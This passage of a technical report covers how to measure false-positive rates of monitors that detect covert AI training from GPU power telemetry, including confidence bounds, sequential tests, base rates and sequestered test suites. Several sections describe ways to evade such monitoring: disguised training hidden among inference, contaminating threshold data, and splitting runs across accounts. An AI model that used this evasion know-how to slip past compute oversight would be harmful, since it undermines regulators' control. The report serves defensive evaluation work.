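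**Thresholds can also go out of date within days.** Kimpson built small references, each from ten windows of text generation spread over about four minutes of one run, using runs on three different days. On average, a reference flagged 11% of the rest of its own run and 29% of the same kind of work on the other days. The full monitor, which drew on recordings from several days, flagged only 0.6% of text generation on a later day. That figure is not directly comparable with those for the small references, which used a different rule for flagging windows. The results still suggest that testers should spread both the fitting data and the threshold data over several sessions.

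**Testers should report recall alongside the false-positive rate**, because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of 0%. They should measure recall at the same threshold, on held-out training workloads. Kimpson recommends positive controls, which are recordings of known training. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the blinded one flagged 0.17%.

Testing a monitor on ordinary training is not always enough to show that it works. In another experiment, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold, as a dishonest operator might. The monitor then missed every window of one disguised training run, although it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Reports should therefore give recall for ordinary and disguised training separately.

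### What a clean result proves

Even if a detector makes no errors on the negative set, its true false-positive rate could be above zero. A short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

Suppose that a share *q* of the workloads in some population would trigger the detector, meaning that it would flag at least one of their recordings in the test. If testers draw *n* workloads at random, the chance that none of them triggers it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

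(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were above the bound, the chance of seeing no false positives would be less than 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Workloads tested, none of which triggers the detector | 95% upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The upper bound on a detector's false-positive rate depends on whether testers count recordings or workloads. If a detector made no errors on Gargiulo and Kulp's 250 non-AI recordings, a tester who counted them as independent tests would report an upper bound of 1.2%. But the recordings come from only 25 workloads, and ten recordings of the same looping kernel are likely to be very similar. Counting workloads instead would give an upper bound of 11.3% on the share of workloads that trigger the detector. A hundred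 more recordings of each workload would improve the estimate for those 25 but would not lower this bound.

Testers need to choose which unit to count before they decide how large the test should be. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a test of a different kind of detector, for which the researchers planned the size by number of trials. When they instead counted the nine configurations behind those trials, the test was too small for its purpose.

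The configurations in that study also contributed very unequal numbers of trials, from 1 to 30. If the results within each group are all alike, the effective number of groups is

(Σ nᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ²

where *nᵢ* is the number of trials in group *i*. Here it was only 5.4 instead of nine. The same formula applies to a negative set in which a few long workloads supply most of the windows.

The bound is valid only if the testers draw the workloads independently and at random from the population they want to describe. How they draw them also determines what *q* means. If each code's chance of selection is proportional to its GPU-hours, *q* is the share of GPU-hours used by codes that trigger the detector, whereas if every code has the same chance, *q* is the share of codes that trigger it.

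A hand-picked suite violates this assumption, and adding more hand-picked workloads does not fix the problem. Testers tend to choose programs that are famous, well documented and easy to install, and the detector's developer has probably tried many of the same ones. The true false-positive rate for other programs could then be well above the bound. A suite of hard negatives is biased in the other direction, toward overstating the rate.

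For example, a clean result on all 67 workloads of the proposed suite would give a bound of 4.4% if they were a random sample. But testers draw only ten of them at random, from the less common codes. A clean result on those ten shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than 25.9% of such codes trigger the detector. A clean result on a stratum of six workloads, such as molecular dynamics, would give a bound of 39.3% even if the six were a random sample.

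A computing centre can reach a bound of 1% with fewer than 299 workloads if it tests its main codes one by one. At NERSC, 50 codes made up 84% of the workload. If a centre with the same distribution tests all 50, draws 59 more from the remaining codes in proportion to their usage, and finds no false positives, the upper bound is 5.0% for the remaining codes and 0.16 × 5.0%, or 0.8%, for the whole centre. This takes 109 codes, but it assumes that the tested inputs represent everything users do with the 50 main codes. That is a strong assumption for a code such as MILC, whose power use varies with its input.

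### Uncertainty when there are errors

Suppose a test has 20 workloads with 50 windows each, and the detector flags 30 of the 1,000 windows, 25 from one workload and 5 from another. The false-positive rate is 3%. The usual formula for a proportion, which assumes independent windows, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.3%. That is much too narrow, because most of the errors come from a single workload that might not have been in the sample.

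A cluster bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 20 workloads at random from the 20 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the false-positive rate from all the windows of the workloads drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In this example the interval is 0% to 8.5%. About 12% of the draws contain neither of the two flagged workloads and so have a rate of zero. The true rate cannot be zero, since the detector has already made errors. The bootstrap is unreliable when so few workloads cause the errors, and the real uncertainty could be larger. When there are no errors, the bootstrap fails completely because every draw gives 0%, and testers need the zero-failure bound instead.

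It also helps to count workloads directly. In the example, 2 of the 20 triggered the detector. If *k* of *n* workloads do so, the upper bound is the value of *q* that solves

Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* workloads from *n*. With *k* = 0 this is the earlier formula. For 2 out of 20 the bound is 28%. A single failure also makes a low bound harder to reach, since a bound of 1% then takes 473 workloads instead of 299.

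A quicker way to widen an interval is to multiply its width by the square root of the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. This method can disagree with the cluster bootstrap. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents' memory, had 36 groups of ten runs (*m* = 10) and a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.077. The design effect was 1.69, so the 360 runs were equivalent to about 213 independent ones. The interval for the measured difference included zero with the design-effect correction but not with the cluster bootstrap. The researchers relied on the bootstrap because it resamples the statistic they calculated, but the evidence is weak when the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

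Correcting for similarity between neighbouring windows is not enough. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied classifiers that recognise human activity from wearable sensors. With windows that overlapped by 75%, they had almost four times as many windows as without overlap, but less than twice as much information. They also simulated pairs of classifiers that were equally accurate on new people, and counted how often a statistical test wrongly found a difference. The intended rate was 5%:

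| Method | Wrongly found a difference |
|---|---|
| Treat all windows as independent | 72.4% |
| Allow for correlation within each recording session | 66.2% |
| Compare averages for each person | 5.5% |

If a claim is about new programs, the bootstrap should resample whole programs, keeping each program's inputs together, just as it would resample whole people for a claim about new people.

Readers of a published study often have only the total rate, so they can't run a cluster bootstrap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a cautious substitute with some of its language model results. It calculates the interval for 670 generated answers to 52 prompts as if there were only 52 observations.

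The same method gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%. If the roughly 10,000 windows in their negative set were independent tests, the interval would be 2.7% to 3.4%. But the windows come from only 56 to 59 workloads, depending on which of their counts is right, and using that number as the sample size gives an interval of about 0.8% to 11%. This is probably too wide if the errors are spread over many workloads, and it still does not account for the bias from choosing the workloads by hand.

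## From a suite's error rate to false alarms in use

Most studies score detectors on windows, but regulators and cloud providers act on jobs or customers. To predict how many false alarms a detector will cause, they need its false-positive rate per job and the number of jobs it will monitor. A false-positive rate that looks low when measured per window can still lead to hundreds of false alarms.

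### From windows to jobs

Rahman and Tajdari's detector flags 3.06% of non-training windows. An hour contains 120 separate 30-second windows, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag in an hour-long job would be

1 − (1 − 0.0306)¹²⁰ = 0.976

or about 98%. The detector would flag almost every innocent job of that length.

Real errors cluster, because neighbouring windows often overlap, a simulation repeats nearly the same time step for hours, and a chip's temperature changes slowly. In the extreme case, where the detector classifies every window of a job the same way, the false-positive rate per job is also 3.06%. The same suite result could therefore mean a rate per job of 3% or 98%.

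A persistence rule raises an alarm only after repeated flags. Kimpson's monitors start an alarm when the detector flags three of five consecutive windows, and end it after five unflagged windows in a row. The table shows the results of applying the three-in-five rule to hour-long jobs with three invented patterns of error. The detector flags 3.06% of all windows in each pattern.

| Pattern of errors | Jobs with at least one flag | Jobs with three flags in five windows |
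|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, at the same rate in every job | 98% | 2% |
| 30% of windows flagged in one job out of ten, 0.07% in the rest | 17% | 10% |
| Same verdict for every window of a job | 3% | 3% |

The rule removes isolated errors but does little about a workload that resembles training throughout. It is also weaker when windows overlap heavily. Kimpson's five-second windows start one second apart, so five consecutive windows cover only nine seconds, and one brief disturbance can affect them all.

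Counting alarms can understate the problem, because one alarm can last for hours. Kimpson's monitor for undeclared work was in alarm almost constantly during 0.95 hours of non-AI programs, but that counts as only four alarms. Testers should report both the number of alarms and the time spent in alarm.

False alarms also increase with the number of GPUs. The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single GPU. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports higher false-positive rates for applicants than for essays, because each applicant submits several essays.

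Testers can't calculate the job-level rate from the window-level rate without knowing how errors cluster, so they should run the complete alarm rule on whole jobs, including all of each job's GPUs, and count the jobs that cause an alarm.

### A sequential test for long jobs

With a persistence rule, a longer job has more chances of a false alarm. A sequential test can instead limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole job, however long it lasts. Kimpson and colleagues added such a test to their datacentre detector in October 2026. It works as follows:

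1. Score 5,000 windows of the null, meaning work that should not cause an alarm. The researchers used simulated datacentres whose main load was inference.
2. Score each new five-minute window and compare its score, *V*, with the null scores. The conformal p-value is *p* = (1 + number of null scores ≥ *V*) / 5,001.
3. Convert the p-value into an e-value, *e* = 1 / (2√*p*).
4. Multiply the e-values of all windows so far.
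5. Raise an alarm when the product first exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate per job. The researchers chose α = 0.001, so the product has to exceed 1,000.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null is true. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes it as the result of a bet against the null. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes everything on each new window. If the null is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence against the null.

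The formula in step 3 meets the definition because its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1:

∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = 1

If the windows are independent, the product also has an average of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is then at most 0.1%.

| Share of null windows that score at least as high | e-value |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4 |
| 1% | 5 |
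| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| All | 0.5 |

A single window cannot raise the alarm, but two windows that score higher than the whole null can, because 35.4² is about 1,250. The test raised three false alarms (0.15%) in 2,000 simulated day-long runs of the null. An alternative rule, which counted the flagged windows at a time fixed in advance, raised two false alarms but caught fewer disguised training runs.

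**The 0.1% limit holds only for work that resembles the null.** The p-value measures how unusual a score is among 5,000 windows of simulated inference. If a climate model's power cycle scored higher than all of them, the test would raise an alarm after ten minutes. If the cycle looked less like training, the alarm would only come later. For one type of disguised training, the detector flagged as few as 8% of the windows in some runs, yet the sequential test caught every run within six hours. A climate simulation with the same scores would cause a false alarm just as reliably.

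The order of a job's phases also affects whether it raises a false alarm. Ordinary windows usually shrink the product, which typically falls to about 10⁻²⁴ after a day of inference. An hour of very training-like activity would therefore raise an alarm at the start of a day-long job, but probably not at the end. Testers should run the detector on complete recordings, with the phases in their original order.

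A computing centre could adapt the test by calculating a separate p-value against each stratum of the suite and keeping the largest. The test would then flag a job only if it looked unusual compared with every stratum, including climate models and molecular dynamics. This would reduce false alarms on the kinds of work in the suite, but the test would also miss more training jobs. It would not reduce false alarms on codes that resemble nothing in the suite.

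If some of the null windows contain hidden training, the false-alarm rate usually falls below the intended level, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). The test then misses more training.

**The limit also assumes independent windows.** Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulations. Reusing the same null windows also makes the p-values depend on each other. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect on Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values. With three times as many test windows as null windows, an intended false-alarm rate of 5% became 20.5%. With a null of 5,000 five-minute windows, monitoring would reach that ratio after 52 days. The result does not apply directly to a product of e-values,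 but it is a reason to test that method on long runs.

Vovk and Wang show that averaging e-values instead of multiplying them is valid under any kind of dependence. But averaging would be useless here, because no e-value can exceed 35.4 with 5,000 null windows and so the average could never reach 1,000.

### How base rates change the meaning of an alarm

Even with a reliable false-positive rate per job, most alarms can be false if training runs are rare. Suppose a centre runs 1,000 simulation jobs and 10 training runs that the detector is meant to find. Rahman and Tajdari's recall was 98.9% per window. If it were the same per job, the detector would find 9.9 of the 10 training runs on average. With π as the share of jobs that are targets, *r* as recall and *f* as the false-positive rate per job,

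precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| False-positive rate per job | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 3% | 30 | 9.9 | 25% |
| 5% | 50 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 25% | 250 | 9.9 | 3.8% |

A pooled false-positive rate is a poor basis for policy, as the 3% and 25% rows show. Rahman and Tajdari's pooled rate of about 3% is compatible with a rate of about 25% on scientific computing. With 1,000 simulations and 10 training runs, one alarm in four would be correct at a 3% rate, but only one in 26 at 25%.

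At least half the alarms will be correct only if the false-positive rate is no higher than the recall multiplied by the ratio of target jobs to other jobs. Here that limit is 0.989 × 10/1,000, or about 1%. With one target job instead of 10, the limit would be about 0.1%, and a test would need about 3,000 randomly chosen workloads with no false positives to establish a rate that low.

An unrepresentative suite can also make a regulator choose the wrong detector. In the invented example below, the regulator has enough staff to investigate 60 alarms. The suite contains few simulations, so it understates detector A's false-positive rate at the centre.

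| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9% | 90% |
| False-positive rate in the suite | 3% | 5% |
| False-positive rate on the centre's simulations | 25% | 5% |
| Alarms the regulator expects | 40 | 59 |
| Alarms the regulator gets | 260 | 59 |
| Training runs found in 60 investigations | 2.3 | 9 |

A has higher recall and fewer false alarms on the suite, so the regulator would choose it. But at the centre, A would produce so many alarms that the staff could investigate fewer than a quarter of them. If they picked alarms at random, they would find 2.3 of the 10 training runs on average. Underestimating the false-positive rate therefore also leads the regulator to miss training.

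A regulator could also make the opposite mistake, reading a result from the hard-negative set as a site's average rate and rejecting a detector that would work well there.

Filtering jobs by size before running the detector can help more than improving the detector. Heim and colleagues expect that only a few of a provider's customers have access to enough chips to train a frontier model. If a size filter left 20 of the 1,000 simulations and all 10 training runs, a 25% false-positive rate would give only five false alarms, and precision would be 66%. But the remaining simulations would be the largest, which are the most likely to resemble training, so their false-positive rate would have to be measured separately. A customer could try to avoid the filter by splitting a training run among several accounts or providers.

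### Different thresholds for regulators and providers

A regulator searching for covert training and a cloud provider checking its customers could reasonably run the same detector at different thresholds.

| | Regulator seeking covert training | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| More costly error | Missing a training run | Reporting an innocent customer |
| Threshold | Lower | Higher |
| Likely response to an alarm | Inspection | Check of the customer's declaration, then questions |
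| Main limit on false alarms | Inspectors' time | Customers' trust and the consequences of a report |
| Most useful suite result | Recall at a manageable number of alarms | False-positive rate per job for each kind of customer |

With a 25% false-positive rate in the example above, inspectors would investigate about 25 innocent jobs for every training run they found. A regulator might accept that if a missed run could be very dangerous and an investigation took only an hour, but a provider that had to report every alarm to the government probably would not.

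Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high for this reason. They were discussing the overall error rate, but a 5% false-positive rate would mean reporting 50 of the 1,000 simulation jobs. They also expected classifiers to be less accurate in practice than in published tests, partly because researchers had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware and probably with unusually uniform software.

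In their proposed process, the provider asks customers to declare what they will run, compares the declarations with the classifier's output, and investigates further if that output is inconclusive. A provider could also set two thresholds, a lower one for contacting the customer and a higher one for considering a report. The suite's results would then need to include recall and the false-positive rate at both.

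An extra rule can sometimes raise recall greatly. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their detector on a type of fine-tuning hidden among inference. The forest fitted only to honest recordings detected 30–74% of it without their rule for dips in current, and 90–100% with the rule. They chose the threshold to add no false alarms on their honest recordings. Most regulators would probably adopt such a rule, but a provider would first want to know how many false alarms it causes on simulations.

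The harm a false alarm does also depends on how easily an innocent operator can clear it up. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to further checks but doesn't itself prove a violation. More power readings may not be enough to clear the operator. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. In the worst case, the hidden computation was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format, because hidden work could use a faster format. Tighter restrictions, including letting inspectors re-run the declared work, reduced this to 5.9% at best. The operator of a wrongly flagged simulation could therefore help its case by letting inspectors re-run the code.

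### Public and sequestered suites

If the suite is public, anyone can check its labels, repeat the measurements and point out missing workloads. Developers can also fit their detectors to it, even unintentionally. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on the proposed suite of 67 workloads, and each version has a 5% chance of flagging any given workload. A single version has a 3% chance of passing without a flag, but if the versions' errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. The developer could then publish a perfect score for a version no better than the other 19.

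A sequestered suite reduces this problem because an independent body keeps the test data secret and runs the detectors itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software in much this way. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, set out the main rules:

- Developers submit finished software, and NIST gives them no images for training it.
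- The software may not adapt to the test data or contact a server.
- Developers can normally submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data.
- NIST reports error rates for whole data sets, for particular population groups and for particular types of image.

In the 20-version example, limiting submissions to three a year would reduce the chance of a perfect score within a year from 48% to 9%.

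The face tests are also a good precedent for reporting each stratum separately. In 2019, NIST published results for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs. The accuracy of most algorithms varied widely between demographic groups, which a single overall error rate would have hidden. A training detector's error rate could similarly vary between scientific fields.

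A detector suite could follow this model closely if it stored recordings of telemetry. The independent body would run each program once for each type of chip and sensor, then run every submitted detector on the recordings. Many of the programs are public, but the body could keep secret the inputs, the number of GPUs and which less common codes it chose. Laboratories with restricted codes could contribute recordings without giving the codes to detector developers.

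NIST started a broader programme of sequestered AI tests in July 2026. NIST aims, among other things, to act as a neutral third party and to use data that the owners don't want to distribute. It also promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores (NIST, 2026). The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video, but not yet training detectors. The programme has only a few data sets so far, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that models may therefore not perform similarly on new data, so a small suite is not representative just because it is kept secret.

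Keeping a suite secret makes its mistakes harder to find. If testers had mislabelled a training run as a simulation, outsiders would see only a higher false-positive rate. It would probably work best for the independent body to publish the labelling rules, the strata and about half of the recordings, and let an outside auditor examine the rest. A large gap between a detector's results on the two halves would suggest that its developer had fitted it to the public half.

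### Keeping the suite up to date

A new chip can change power levels, clock speeds and the length of a time step, and a new version of a simulation code can move work to the GPU or use lower-precision numbers. Testers should therefore re-record a sample of the suite after any major change in chips, drivers, power management or scientific codes. A yearly review could also add workloads that have become common and give less weight to those that few people still run.

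Each edition needs a version number, and testers should run some detectors on both the old and new editions to keep the results comparable. When NIST obtains a new set of photographs, it similarly runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on it. The independent body could then publish the old secret recordings, which would let outsiders check past results without exposing the current test.

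### What to report with every false-positive rate

A false-positive rate should come with enough information for a regulator or provider to estimate how many false alarms to expect:

- the detector's target, and the rules for labelling borderline workloads;
- the unit of the rate, the length and overlap of the windows, and the rule that turns flags into an alarm;
- the threshold, the data behind it, and recall at the same threshold for both ordinary and disguised training;
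- the edition of the suite, the weights, the rate for each stratum and the highest rate for any workload;
- the number of workloads, runs and hours, with a confidence bound that treats workloads as the sample;
- which workloads the developer had access to, and how many earlier versions of the detector the testers had scored;
- the sensor, sampling rate, type of chip and number of GPUs;
- the assumed number of target and non-target jobs, if the report also gives precision.
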